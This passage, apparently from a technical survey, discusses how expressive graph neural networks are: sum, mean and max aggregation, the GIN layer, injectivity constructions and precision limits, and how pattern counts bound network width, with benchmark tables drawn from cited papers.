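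A recurrent network repeats the same layer for any number of rounds, so it can decide whether a path leads from v to a red node, which no network of fixed depth can do. Each node starts at 0 and switches to 1 if it is red or has a neighbour with value 1, and the network accepts v once its value is 1. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, found logics that exactly match what such networks can compute. With real numbers, the logic is graded modal logic with infinitely long "or" statements, such as "v is red, or has a red neighbour, or has a neighbour with a red neighbour, and so on". With floating-point numbers, it is a modal logic with counting and rules that the nodes apply repeatedly. Networks with real numbers can compute more in general, but the two kinds are equally powerful for properties definable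 in monadic second-order logic (MSO). Neither kind can separate two nodes with the same stable colour, so neither can decide whether a node lies in a triangle.

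## Choosing between sum, mean and max aggregation

The d-pattern records a node's neighbours as a multiset. Sum aggregation can preserve the whole multiset if the network first maps the neighbours' vectors to suitable codes. Mean and max aggregation lose part of it, whatever mapping the network applies first.

### What each aggregation keeps

Xu and colleagues showed that, with the best possible map applied to each value first, mean gives two multisets the same result exactly when every value makes up the same share of both. Max gives them the same result exactly when the same values occur in both. So, as in a global readout, sum keeps the counts, mean keeps the proportions, and max keeps only which values occur.

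Suppose red is the vector (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1). The table compares three neighbour sets, two at a time.

| Neighbour sets | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| {red, blue} and {red, red, blue} | different: (1, 1), (2, 1) | different: (1/2, 1/2), (2/3, 1/3) | same: (1, 1) |
| {red, blue} and {red, red, blue, blue} | different: (1, 1), (2, 2) | same: (1/2, 1/2) | same: (1, 1) |
| {red, red, blue} and {red, red, blue, blue} | different: (2, 1), (2, 2) | different: (2/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2) | same: (1, 1) |

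Max never separates two sets that mean merges, because the proportions determine which values occur.

The mean pattern of depth d is defined like the d-pattern, but with the proportions of the neighbours' patterns in place of their multiset. The max pattern uses the set of patterns that occur among the neighbours. The earlier induction then shows that nodes with the same mean pattern get the same output from every mean network of depth d, and likewise for max.

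At depth 2 the losses can add up. Take the tree from the previous section, with edges A–B, B–C, B–D, D–E and E–F and red nodes A, C and F, and also the triangle with a tail, which has no features. They have the following numbers of distinct patterns:

| Graph | Depth | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with three red nodes | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Tree with three red nodes | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
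| Triangle with a tail | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle with a tail | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the tree, max gives B and E the same representation after one layer, although B has two red neighbours and E has one. Sum and mean separate A from F in the second layer, because A is next to B and F is next to E. Max cannot separate A from F at any depth, because it has already given B and E the same representation.

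In the triangle with a tail, all nodes start out the same, so mean and max aggregation give every node the same result at every layer. This happens in any graph without node features in which every node has a neighbour.

### When the weaker pattern is enough

If a node's neighbours all have different values, their multiset of values is simply a set, and a suitable mean or max layer loses no information. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason mean networks do well at tasks such as classifying articles by subject, where node features are rich and rarely repeat.

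If each node has its degree as a feature, a mean network can also recover the counts by multiplying the proportions by the degree. *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (2026) makes this point for networks that feed precomputed neighbourhood statistics to an ordinary classifier. Max still cannot recover the counts when given the degree, since {red, red, blue} and {red, blue, blue} both have three members and the same two colours.

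The mean is useful when the proportions of different kinds of neighbour matter. If most of an article's neighbours are about biology, the article probably is too, whether it has 5 neighbours or 500. Schönherr and Lutz add that the mean works well with random sampling. A node with a million neighbours can average over a random hundred of them and get nearly the same answer. Max suits tasks in which a single neighbour of some kind decides the answer, and repeated neighbours do not change its result.

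The mean also has an advantage when degrees change between training and use. Suppose the largest degree in training is 100. A node with 1,000 neighbours, 600 of them red, then has a d-pattern that does not occur in training, but its depth-1 mean pattern matches that of a node with 6 red neighbours out of 10. If the correct answer depends on the proportion of red neighbours, a mean network carries over to the larger node without extra learning. If the answer depends on their number, a mean network without degree features cannot learn it even on the training graphs. Adding the degree as a one-hot feature removes the advantage, because the encoding has no position for a degree outside the training range.

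### The 2018 experiments

Xu and colleagues compared the three aggregations on nine graph-classification datasets, four of molecules and proteins and five of social networks. The networks had five layers, counting the input layer, and differed only in aggregation and in whether each layer applied a two-layer neural network or a single linear map with ReLU. Every node had the same feature in the two Reddit datasets, while each node's feature was its degree in the other three social datasets.

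Networks that used sum aggregation and two-layer maps fitted the training data almost perfectly wherever colour refinement could distinguish the graphs. Networks that used mean or max aggregation fitted many datasets much less closely. No network had higher training accuracy than a standard classifier that uses counts of colour-refinement patterns.

The differences on held-out graphs were mostly smaller. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the networks with two-layer maps:

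| Dataset | Type | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-BINARY | social | 92.4 | 50.0 | not run |
| REDDIT-MULTI5K | social | 57.5 | 20.0 | not run |
| COLLAB | social | 80.2 | 79.2 | not run |
| IMDB-BINARY | social | 75.1 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| IMDB-MULTI | social | 52.3 | 52.3 | 51.1 |
| MUTAG | molecules | 89.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| NCI1 | molecules | 82.7 | 80.9 | 77.8 |
| PROTEINS | proteins | 76.2 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
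| PTC | molecules | 64.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 |

Max aggregation ran out of memory on three datasets. On IMDB, PROTEINS and PTC, the differences between aggregators are smaller than the variation across the ten folds.

On Reddit, the mean network did no better than guessing, partly because of its aggregation and partly because of its readout. With identical features, mean aggregation gives every node the same vector. All the networks used a mean readout on the social datasets, so the mean network also gave every graph the same vector. A sum readout would at least have preserved the number of nodes, which is informative. In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2019), a model that ignored all edges and summed over identical node features reached 72.1% accuracy on REDDIT-BINARY.

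Xu and colleagues also gave the mean network node degrees as input, which raised its accuracy to 71.2% on REDDIT-BINARY and 41.3% on REDDIT-MULTI5K. In principle, it then had all the information the sum network had, so the remaining 21-point gap on REDDIT-BINARY must come from how the network was built and trained.

### Later benchmarks

The scores in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose the number of training epochs using the same folds on which they reported accuracy. *A Fair Comparison* reran GIN, their sum network, with separate test folds. GIN scored 80.0% on NCI1, 73.3% on PROTEINS and 89.9% on REDDIT-BINARY with degree features. On PROTEINS, a model that ignored the edges and only counted the nodes of each type reached 75.8%, ahead of all five graph networks tested, so results on that dataset can't be used to decide which way of aggregating over edges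 is better.

*When Design Rules Break* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compared the aggregations on 24 node-classification datasets, changing only the aggregation in a two-layer GIN without normalisation. On the older benchmarks, the best predictor of their relative accuracy was label informativeness, which measures how much a neighbour's label reveals about a node's own. Sum had higher average accuracy than mean on all eight datasets where label informativeness was at least 0.4, such as the citation network Cora (75.5% to 68.6%). Mean did better on some datasets with low informativeness, such as Minesweeper (82.9 to 72.4).

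Five Facebook friendship networks were exceptions to the rule. The task was to predict each user's gender, which is almost unrelated to their friends' genders, yet sum beat mean by 5 to 10 points. Replacing the node features with random noise widened the gap on the three networks where Sharma and Sharma could test this, so the useful signal lies in the graph structure. Max also beat mean on all five networks. Synthetic graphs with equally high degrees did not reproduce the effect, and its cause is still unknown.

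Some of the largest gaps between aggregators had little to do with information. On Amazon-Photo, a network of products that people buy together, sum reached 89.9% and mean 33.3%. Batch normalisation narrowed that gap from 57 points to 14, but it widened the gap on the Facebook networks.

The results are also specific to GIN. On most datasets where neighbours tend to share a label, older architectures, including GCN and a version of GraphSAGE that averages, did better than every GIN variant. For whole graphs, *Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025) found that improved versions of three classic architectures ranked in the top three on all 14 datasets. The GCN version, which scales messages by degree, did especially well on two peptide datasets. An aggregation's power to separate patterns is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless the task depends on patterns that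 a weaker aggregation merges.

### One network for graphs of every size

The theorem that seemed for some years to settle the choice in favour of sum has two limits, which Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023) pointed out in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*. It allows a different network for each graph size, and it concerns telling graphs apart, not computing a given function of them. The theorem underlies Grohe's 2021 statement that summation was more expressive than max or mean and sufficient for the full power of graph networks.

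Suppose the centre of a star has the feature 0, its k leaves all have the feature c, a positive whole number, and the correct output at the centre is c. One mean layer or one max layer computes this exactly. A sum layer gives the centre kc. The centre can also obtain k by counting its leaves, but it then has to divide kc by k, which a ReLU network cannot do accurately over an unlimited range. More layers do not help, because the sum multiplies everything the leaves send by k.

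Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that no sum network with ReLU can approximate c to within a fixed error on every star. For each such network, the output at the centre always equals the value of one of finitely many polynomials in k and c, and for any permitted error there is a star on which all of these polynomials differ from c by more than that error.

The problem can also arise without features. An example is a centre joined to k middle nodes, each joined to the same c outer nodes. The correct output at the centre is again c. A sum layer followed by a mean layer can compute this. The sum layer gives each middle node its number of neighbours, c + 1, and the mean layer averages these equal values at the centre. Subtracting 1 then gives c. With sum layers only, the centre receives k(c + 1), and the network again has to divide by k.

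This is consistent with the equivalence between sum networks and colour refinement on bounded graphs, because the pattern of the centre does determine c. If k and c are at most 100, there are only 10,000 stars, and a large enough sum network can give each its own code and then map the codes to the right answers. A higher limit may require a larger network. Similarly, Grohe notes in *Logic and the Power of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* that the size of a network separating two given graphs can be polynomial in their size, but the network still depends on the graphs.

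Sum aggregation showed the same weakness in experiments. Rosenbluth and colleagues trained two-layer networks on all the stars with k and c up to 100 and tested them on values up to 1,000. The mean network's relative error stayed below 0.0001. With k = 500, the sum network's relative error was about 1 even for values of c that had occurred in training, which is no better than always answering 0. On the graphs with middle nodes, the network combining sum and mean had an error of about 0.1, much lower than that of the sum network.

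Sum has the advantage in other settings. Without degree features, mean and max networks cannot count neighbours, because on stars with equal features their outputs stay below a fixed limit regardless of the number of leaves. If all input features lie between 0 and 1, a sum network can approximate any mean or max network to any accuracy on graphs of every size. Its size grows polynomially with the required accuracy and exponentially with the depth of the network it approximates. Scaling the features to a fixed range before training therefore removes the star example in which sum fails, but not the example with middle nodes, where the large numbers arise inside the network.

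The result changes if the network can divide. Hauke and Wałęga (2026), in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, consider yes-or-no properties of nodes on graphs of every size and let COMBINE be any function. A sum network can then compute the mean by appending a 1 to every vector, adding the vectors, and dividing by the last coordinate of the total. In this setting, sum can express strictly more properties than mean, and mean strictly more than max.

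Hauke and Wałęga compute a maximum from a mean by encoding each value as a vector of ones followed by zeros. If the possible values are 1, 2 and 3, their codes are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). For neighbours with values 1, 2 and 2, the mean of the codes is (1, 2/3, 0). Replacing every positive entry with 1 gives (1, 1, 0), the code for the maximum, 2. This replacement jumps from 0 to 1, which no continuous COMBINE can do, so the result agrees with the earlier finding that continuous mean networks cannot express everything that max networks can.

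Hauke and Wałęga conjecture that sum networks cannot do everything mean networks can when COMBINE is only a linear map followed by ReLU, but the question is still open. Their candidate for a property that separates the two takes the fraction of red nodes among each neighbour's own neighbours and requires the average of these fractions to exceed one half.

### Mixing aggregations

Sum, mean and max each fail to distinguish some multisets, so one might use several aggregations at once. On raw numbers, for example, neither sum nor mean distinguishes {1, 3} from {2, 2}, and max does not distinguish {1, 3} from {2, 3}. Sum and max together distinguish all three multisets. *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* cites a result of Corso and colleagues that no single continuous aggregation can preserve every multiset of real numbers.

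Corso and colleagues' architecture, PNA, combines mean, max, min and standard deviation and scales the results by degree. In Sharma and Sharma's comparison, it beat the best single-aggregation GIN on only 9 of 19 datasets, and it lost by 9 to 16 points on the three citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. PubMed has only 60 labelled training nodes in the standard split, which may have been too few for a network with more inputs to choose from. Rosenbluth and colleagues give a similar reason for the larger errors of their combined network, which had to learn which of the two aggregations to use in each layer.

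Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2026) study networks in which each layer uses either max or sum and the weights on the vectors are non-negative (*From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back*). They prove that each sum can be replaced by one over a bounded number of neighbours without changing any output, so the network counts only up to a fixed limit. Each network is therefore equivalent to a finite set of if-then rules, which an algorithm can extract. These networks matched or beat the best existing methods at predicting missing facts in knowledge graphs.

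Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that ReLU networks, even with any finite combination of sum, mean and max, can approximate a function of a node's degree on stars of every size only if the function approaches a polynomial as the degree grows. These networks therefore cannot approximate the square root of the degree on all stars, although a node's 1-pattern determines it exactly.

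## Building a network that gives each pattern its own output

Sum aggregation can preserve a node's multiset of neighbours, but only if the neighbours' vectors are suitable codes. A layer is injective if it gives different results whenever the node's own vector or the multiset of its neighbours' vectors differs. If different features have different initial vectors and all d layers are injective, nodes with different d-patterns get different outputs. The proof is again by induction. If nodes with different (t−1)-patterns have different vectors, then two nodes with different t-patterns give layer t different inputs, and an injective layer gives them different outputs.

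### Codes that survive addition

We can number the colours 1, 2, 3, ... and replace colour i with $10^{-i}$. If red is colour 1 and blue is colour 2, the neighbours {red, red, blue} add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21. The first decimal place is the number of red neighbours and the second is the number of blue ones, so the sum determines the multiset. This works as long as no colour occurs more than nine times. If nodes can have up to N neighbours, powers of N + 1 replace powers of 10.

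Xu and colleagues proved the general statement for multisets of bounded size whose members come from a countable set, meaning a set whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They showed that there is a function f for which the sum of f(x) is different for every such multiset. Any function of the multiset can then be written as $\varphi\big(\sum_x f(x)\big)$, because each sum comes from only one multiset.

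To repeat the step, the network gives each distinct result a new colour number and encodes that number in the same way. In the triangle with a tail, the colours after round 1 are 1 for a, b, d and e, 2 for c, and 3 for f. The neighbours' codes add up to 0.11 at a, b and d, 0.3 at c, 0.101 at e and 0.1 at f. Each of these four sums corresponds to one of the graph's four 2-patterns.

### The Graph Isomorphism Network

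A layer must also account for the node's own colour. Adding the node's code to the sum of its neighbours' codes, as the GCN does, would give the same result for a red node with one blue neighbour and a blue node with one red neighbour. Xu and colleagues multiply the node's own code by 1 + ε and prove that any irrational ε gives a different result for every combination of node colour and neighbour colours.

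Suppose that two nodes with colours c and c′ get the same result. If c = c′, their own terms cancel, so their neighbours' sums agree and their neighbours' colours form the same multiset. If c ≠ c′, moving the terms with ε to one side shows that ε(f(c) − f(c′)) equals a combination of codes with whole-number coefficients, which is rational because the codes are rational. But ε is irrational and f(c) − f(c′) is a non-zero rational number, so their product is irrational and this case cannot occur.

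This gives the layer of the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN):

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big(\big(1+\varepsilon^{(t)}\big)\, h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

The MLP is an ordinary neural network with at least one hidden layer. It identifies the pattern that produced the sum and outputs that pattern's code for the next sum. One-hot features need no encoding before the first layer, because their sum already counts each colour.

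A single linear map followed by ReLU cannot always replace the MLP. Without a bias, ReLU(Wx) equals x · ReLU(W) for positive x, so the multisets {1, 3} and {2, 2} both sum to 4 · ReLU(W) for every W. A bias separates this pair, since ReLU(x − 2) sums to 1 over the first and 0 over the second. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, sum networks with single linear maps were at most 2.4 percentage points behind those with MLPs in test accuracy, and slightly ahead on two of the nine datasets.

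The ε term mattered even less. Networks fitted the training data equally well whether ε was learned or fixed at 0. The fixed version had higher test accuracy on eight datasets and tied on the ninth, but its lead never exceeded 0.9 points, less than the variation between folds. There is a theoretical reason for this on graphs without node features. If every layer injectively encodes the multiset formed by a node and its neighbours, that multiset also determines the node's own previous value. The multiset's size gives the node's degree after one round, and in each later round its values determine those of the round before. The node's own colour can get lost only when the nodes have features that the structure does not determine, as in the red and blue example.

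### Running out of digits

The decimal code needs a separate digit for each pattern. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so a computer stores $0.1 + 10^{-9}$ as the same number as 0.1. A neighbour of colour 9 therefore has no effect on the sum if another neighbour has colour 1. With 64-bit numbers, the same happens to colour 18. A thousand patterns would need a thousand digits, or about 3,300 bits.

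A one-hot code avoids this by giving each pattern its own coordinate, so that all sums are small whole numbers, but the vector must be as long as the list of patterns. The 2018 proof by Morris and colleagues uses a related idea, but requires only that the vectors for the colours be linearly independent. A linear map can turn such vectors into one-hot codes, and the sum then counts the neighbours of each colour.

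The next step turns these counts into new linearly independent vectors. The network multiplies the counts by the powers 1, n, n², and so on, where n is the number of nodes, and adds them up to get a different whole number for each combination of counts. It then compares this number with a list of thresholds. In round 2 of the triangle with a tail, n is 6 and the weights are 1, 6 and 36:

| Nodes | Neighbours of colours 1, 2, 3 | Weighted sum | Above 40, 20, 5, 2? |
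|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1, 0, 1 | 37 | −1, +1, +1, +1 |
| a, b, d | 1, 1, 0 | 7 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| c | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | −1, −1, −1, +1 |
| f | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |

Each row differs from the next in exactly one place, so the four vectors are linearly independent and the next round can begin. On any graph, the vectors have at most 2n entries. Each round takes two ReLU layers because one cannot produce the +1 and −1 outputs. The thresholds must lie between the sums that occur, so the weights depend on the graph. The weighted sum still needs one base-n digit per colour, so this network has the precision problem too.

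### Any chosen output for every pattern

Yehudai and colleagues state a stronger result in their 2021 paper, as Theorem 4.3. Let C be a finite set of colours and P a finite set of d-patterns from graphs whose nodes have at most N neighbours. Choose any real number for each pattern in P. Then some ReLU network with d + 2 layers outputs exactly the chosen number at every node with that pattern, and its width is at most

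$$\max\big\{(N+1)^d\,|C|,\ 2\sqrt{|P|}\big\}.$$

If the set of colours is finite and node degree is bounded, there are only finitely many d-patterns, so a single network could cover graphs with any number of nodes, such as all molecules built from a given list of elements.

The proof starts from one-hot features. In the first layer, the sum over the neighbours gives the number of neighbours of each colour. For each colour and each k from 1 to N, the network then computes a flag that is 1 if exactly k neighbours have that colour and 0 otherwise. Since the count n is a whole number, three ReLU terms are enough:

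$$[n = k] = \mathrm{ReLU}(n-k+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(n-k-1).$$

The layer also copies the node's own vector, so the width grows from |C| to N|C| + |C| = (N + 1)|C|. Each further layer multiplies the width by N + 1.

The last two layers act on each node separately. Their construction relies on a theorem of Yun and colleagues that a three-layer ReLU network of width $2\sqrt{K}$ can map any K distinct points to any chosen values between −1 and 1. Multiplying the output by the largest target extends this to values outside that range.

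### A gap in the proof

The proof is correct for d = 1 but fails from the second layer on, because it assumes that each coordinate of the sum counts the neighbours with one particular pattern. This is true in the first layer because one-hot features have one coordinate per 0-pattern. After the first layer, the vectors have one flag per colour and count. A node with one red and two blue neighbours has two flags set, "one red" and "two blue", and no single flag for the combination.

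Take a red node v with two red neighbours. One of them has one red and one blue neighbour, and the other has two red and two blue neighbours. Take another red node w, also with two red neighbours, but one of these has one red and two blue neighbours, and the other has two red and one blue. (These counts include v and w themselves.) Both graphs can be trees with seven nodes. The flags of the neighbours are:

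| Node | One red | Two red | One blue | Two blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour of v | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second neighbour of v | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum at v | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First neighbour of w | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second neighbour of w | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum at w | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nodes v and w also have the same 1-pattern, so their own vectors agree, and the second layer gives them the same result. The remaining layers process each node separately, so they also give v and w the same output. But the 2-patterns of v and w differ, so according to the theorem there is a network that outputs, say, 0 at v and 1 at w, which the network in the proof cannot do.

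The network can still produce the promised outputs if it uses one indicator per pattern. In each message-passing layer before the last, it combines the node's own indicator and its neighbour counts into a single number that differs for every pattern. Powers of N + 1 work as weights, as does almost any random choice. If K patterns occur at that depth, with the numbers $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_K$, then K ReLU units are enough, one that switches on just below $s_1$ and one at each of $s_1, \dots, s_{K-1}$. Their outputs for the K patterns are linearly independent, as in the construction of Morris and colleagues, so the next layer's weights can turn them into indicators. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) contains a similar result for any finite set of graphs. It scales the colour vectors to whole numbers and obtains each colour's indicator from an "AND" of two adjacent flags.

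The last message-passing layer only has to output the number of neighbours with each (d−1)-pattern, with N + 1 added to the coordinate of the node's own (d−1)-pattern. No neighbour count exceeds N, so the node's own pattern is the one whose coordinate is greater than N. The two final layers then work as before. The repaired network has d + 2 layers and width $\max\{K, 2\sqrt{|P|}\}$, where K is now the number of different (d−1)-patterns that occur.

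The repaired proof does not establish the width in the theorem, because K can be larger than that width. With two colours and degrees up to 4, there are more than 20,000 possible 2-patterns, so a set of 10,000 3-patterns can contain close to 10,000 different 2-patterns. The theorem states a width of 250 for this case, while the repaired proof needs nearly 10,000. A different construction might still reach 250. The gap does not affect the results that Yehudai and colleagues derive from the theorem, because those results use only the free choice of outputs, including wrong outputs on patterns that never occur in training.

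### How wide the network has to be

A one-hot code is far longer than necessary. *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with short random codes, for graphs without node features. Each pattern gets a string of random bits, and each node adds up its neighbours' strings coordinate by coordinate. If two nodes have different multisets of neighbour patterns, their sums are equal in any one coordinate with probability at most 1/2. With 40 coordinates, the sums are equal in all of them with probability at most $2^{-40}$, less than one in a trillion.

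The network then has to turn each sum into a new string. It multiplies the coordinates by random whole numbers, adds the products, and takes the remainder after division by a prime larger than 2n, where n is the number of nodes. The remainder picks the new string from a list of random strings. Storing the list would make the network large, so a small pseudorandom generator built from ReLU units computes the entries when needed. Each message has on the order of log n bits, and the number of weights per layer grows like a power of log n. All nodes use the same random weights, so, unlike with random node features, the only possible error is giving two different patterns the same output.

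Aamand and colleagues also proved that messages cannot be much shorter. In a graph made of separate stars of many different sizes, each node must receive enough information to determine the size of its star within two rounds, which requires on the order of log n bits on some edge. They simulated the arithmetic on the citation graph Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, using truly random strings and without running an actual network. Strings of 35 bits, about three times log₂ n, reproduced every round of colour refinement in all 30 trials.

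One number per node is enough if the activation function is analytic and not a polynomial. An analytic function equals its power series near every point. The logistic function, the hyperbolic tangent and the sine are analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a kink at 0. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with such an activation, almost every choice of weights gives different multisets different sums. For any two different multisets, the difference between their sums is an analytic function of the weights that is not zero everywhere, so the weights that make it zero have volume zero. If there are countably many possible features, there are only countably many pairs of multisets, so all the bad weights together still have volume zero, and randomly drawn weights succeed with probability 1.

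Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024), in *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs*, found a shorter proof with a single parameter γ. They observed that Morris and colleagues require more than necessary. Neighbour counts are whole numbers, so the codes only have to be linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. Single real numbers can satisfy this, for example √2, √3, √5 and the square roots of the other primes. If red is √2 and blue is √3, then {red, red, blue} gives 2√2 + √3, and no other multiset does. On a graph with n nodes, their layer is

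$$f^{(t+1)}(v) = \sigma\Big(\gamma\Big(n\, f^{(t)}(v) + \sum_{u \in N(v)} f^{(t)}(u)\Big)\Big).$$

A node has at most n − 1 neighbours, so only its own code has a coefficient of n or more. For example, on a path of three nodes, a red centre with one red and one blue neighbour gets 4√2 + √3 inside the brackets. The coefficient of √2 is at least 3, so the node is red, and subtracting 3√2 leaves √2 + √3, which corresponds to one red and one blue neighbour.

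The outputs of σ must again be linearly independent over the rationals. Suppose the numbers in brackets are $x_1, \dots, x_m$, all different and positive. For fixed rational coefficients $\lambda_i$, not all zero, the combination $\sum_i \lambda_i\, \sigma(\gamma x_i)$ is an analytic function of γ. If it were zero for every γ, all its derivatives at 0 would vanish, so $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i^k$ would be zero for every k with $\sigma^{(k)}(0) \neq 0$. Since σ is not a polynomial, there are infinitely many such k. This is impossible, because for large k the nonzero term with the largest $x_i$ is greater in absolute value than the sum of the others. The combination is therefore zero for at most countably many γ. There are only countably many choices of coefficients, so the outputs are linearly independent for all but countably many values of γ.

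No network of fixed size can do the same on graphs of every size with ReLU or any other piecewise polynomial activation. *On the Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Khalife and Basu, 2023) proves this using trees of depth two, where the root has m children with degrees $k_1, \dots, k_m$. After a fixed number of rounds, the root's value is a piecewise polynomial in these degrees. Its polynomial degree does not grow with m, and reordering the children does not change its value. A symmetric polynomial of low degree depends only on a few totals. For example, one of degree 2 depends only on m, the sum of the $k_i$ and the sum of their squares, so it has the same value for {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 7}, which both have sum 12 and sum of squares 62. For higher degrees, Khalife and Basu use a counting argument. When m is large enough, there are more multisets of child degrees than possible combinations of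 totals, so two different trees must get the same value.

They also show that two rounds with a single unit can separate the roots of all such trees if the activation is the exponential, the logistic function or the hyperbolic tangent. With the exponential, the root can add up $e^{k_i}$ over its children. Different multisets of whole numbers give different sums because e is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. These results are consistent with the ReLU constructions above, which work because the number of patterns is finite.

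### How many digits one number needs

These results reduce width by using more precise numbers, since a single exact real number has unlimited digits. A code that gives each pattern its own value needs at least log₂(number of patterns) bits, however many coordinates hold those bits. Amir and colleagues give no upper limit on the bits their network needs. Bravo and colleagues tested random values of γ on two collections of 300 random graphs, and nearly every value reproduced colour refinement on all of them at once. The number of bits required seemed to grow only logarithmically with graph size.

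Different patterns can still get nearly equal values. For example, the sums for {x, x} and {x − δ, x + δ} differ by f(x − δ) + f(x + δ) − 2f(x), which for small δ is roughly δ² times the second derivative of f at x. If δ is 0.001, the sums differ by about a millionth. Amir and colleagues prove that no sum of this form keeps distances in proportion if f is differentiable at even one point. If f is piecewise linear, the sums are equal whenever all three values lie on the same linear piece, so a fixed ReLU network gives such multisets the same sum if features can be any real numbers.

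They also compared activations on 600 graphs from standard collections, counting the graphs on which a network's grouping of the nodes after three layers differed from colour refinement:

| Width | Hyperbolic tangent, SiLU or sine | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the smooth networks, the outputs for nodes with different patterns typically differed by about 0.1, but the closest differed by about $10^{-7}$, roughly the smallest difference that 32-bit numbers near 1 can represent. Amir and colleagues do not claim that smooth activations work better in practice, and with 100 coordinates ReLU made no errors either.

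A narrow network can also be complex. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (Daniëls and Geerts, 2024) constructs arbitrarily large sets of graphs on which a network with one layer, one number per node and one parameter can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling. The digits of the parameter encode the labels.

### What one round of refinement costs

*How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures how many layers and message bits a network needs for one round of colour refinement. It considers graphs without node features and allows unlimited computation at each node. After one exchange of messages, a node knows its own colour and its neighbours' colours. The hard part is giving each distinct combination in the graph its own short new name. There are far more possible combinations than short names, so a network with fixed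 weights has to choose names according to which combinations occur in the graph, including those at distant nodes.

Let D be the graph's diameter, m its number of edges and B the number of bits in a message. Cui and colleagues construct graphs on which a network with fixed weights that must never fail needs at least on the order of D + m/B layers for one round. With a million edges and messages of 64 32-bit numbers, m/B is almost 500. In the proof, two distant parts of the graph each encode a long string of bits, and two nodes may get the same name only if the strings are equal. To check this without error, the network has to send about as many bits as the strings contain. The constructions with one indicator per pattern avoid needing this many layers by using very long messages, and the one-number constructions avoid it by assuming unlimited precision.

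If a small probability of failure p is acceptable, one layer with random weights is enough, provided there are at least $3n^2/(2p)$ names. For 1,000 nodes and p = 1%, that is 150 million names, or 28 bits per message. The network also needs on the order of log n random bits, and Cui and colleagues prove that a shallow network with short messages cannot work with substantially fewer. However, if the number of names is only proportional to n, one layer with such short messages is not enough, even with random weights.

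If the weights may depend on the graph, one layer and messages of log₂ n bits are always enough, or 10 bits for 1,000 nodes. But finding those weights can be slow when the graph is spread over many machines that exchange messages only along its edges. Cui and colleagues show that if each round of adjusting the weights runs the d-layer network once forwards and once backwards, some graphs need at least on the order of D/d + m/(dB) rounds. This bound comes from graphs built to be difficult, and it does not apply to ordinary training on a computer that has access to the whole graph.

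### Whether training finds such weights

If the activation is smooth, almost any random weights tell the patterns apart in exact arithmetic, without training. Training is still needed to map the patterns to the right answers, and the constructions offer little guidance on that. The hand-built networks use weights as large as powers of N + 1, with one power per pattern, whereas training usually starts from small random weights. None of the existence proofs above shows that gradient descent finds a network that gives each pattern its own chosen output.

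In the experiments described earlier, the sum networks of Xu and colleagues fitted their training graphs almost perfectly, but Zopf's single-layer networks and some of the readout networks of Barceló and colleagues fell well short of the accuracy possible at their depth.

Very small gaps between patterns may be part of the difficulty, because a classifier needs very large weights to give different answers to two nodes whose values differ by $10^{-7}$. Amir and colleagues leave open whether training can widen such gaps. One can measure the gaps in a particular trained network by colouring the nodes for d rounds, grouping them by pattern, and finding the smallest distance between vectors from different groups. If that distance is close to rounding error, the network cannot make practical use of the difference between those two patterns.

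## Counting patterns and what the counts prove

The networks built in the previous section grow with the number of patterns they have to separate. If features come from a finite set C and no node has more than N neighbours, that number has an exact formula. The formula gives a lower bound on the memory a network needs at each node. Similar counts can show that two architectures differ and how much an extra layer could add. But a count does not show which patterns an architecture separates or whether the task depends on the difference.

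### Trees that never turn straight back

Unfolding trees are awkward to count because their parts are not independent. Every child u of the root v has a copy of v among its own children. In graphs without features and with degrees up to 3, for example, a 1-pattern is just a degree from 0 to 3. Any neighbour of v has v as a neighbour, so its degree must be 1, 2 or 3. Nodes with 0, 1, 2 and 3 neighbours therefore have 1 + 3 + 6 + 10 = 20 possible 2-patterns in total. Allowing neighbours of degree 0 would give 1 + 4 + 10 + 20 = 35.

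Deeper patterns have more of these constraints, and leaving out the copies removes all of them. Let the trimmed tree $S_d(v)$ contain only the walks from v that never turn straight back. Its branch at a neighbour u, cut off after k steps, is $S_k(u \setminus v)$. In symbols,

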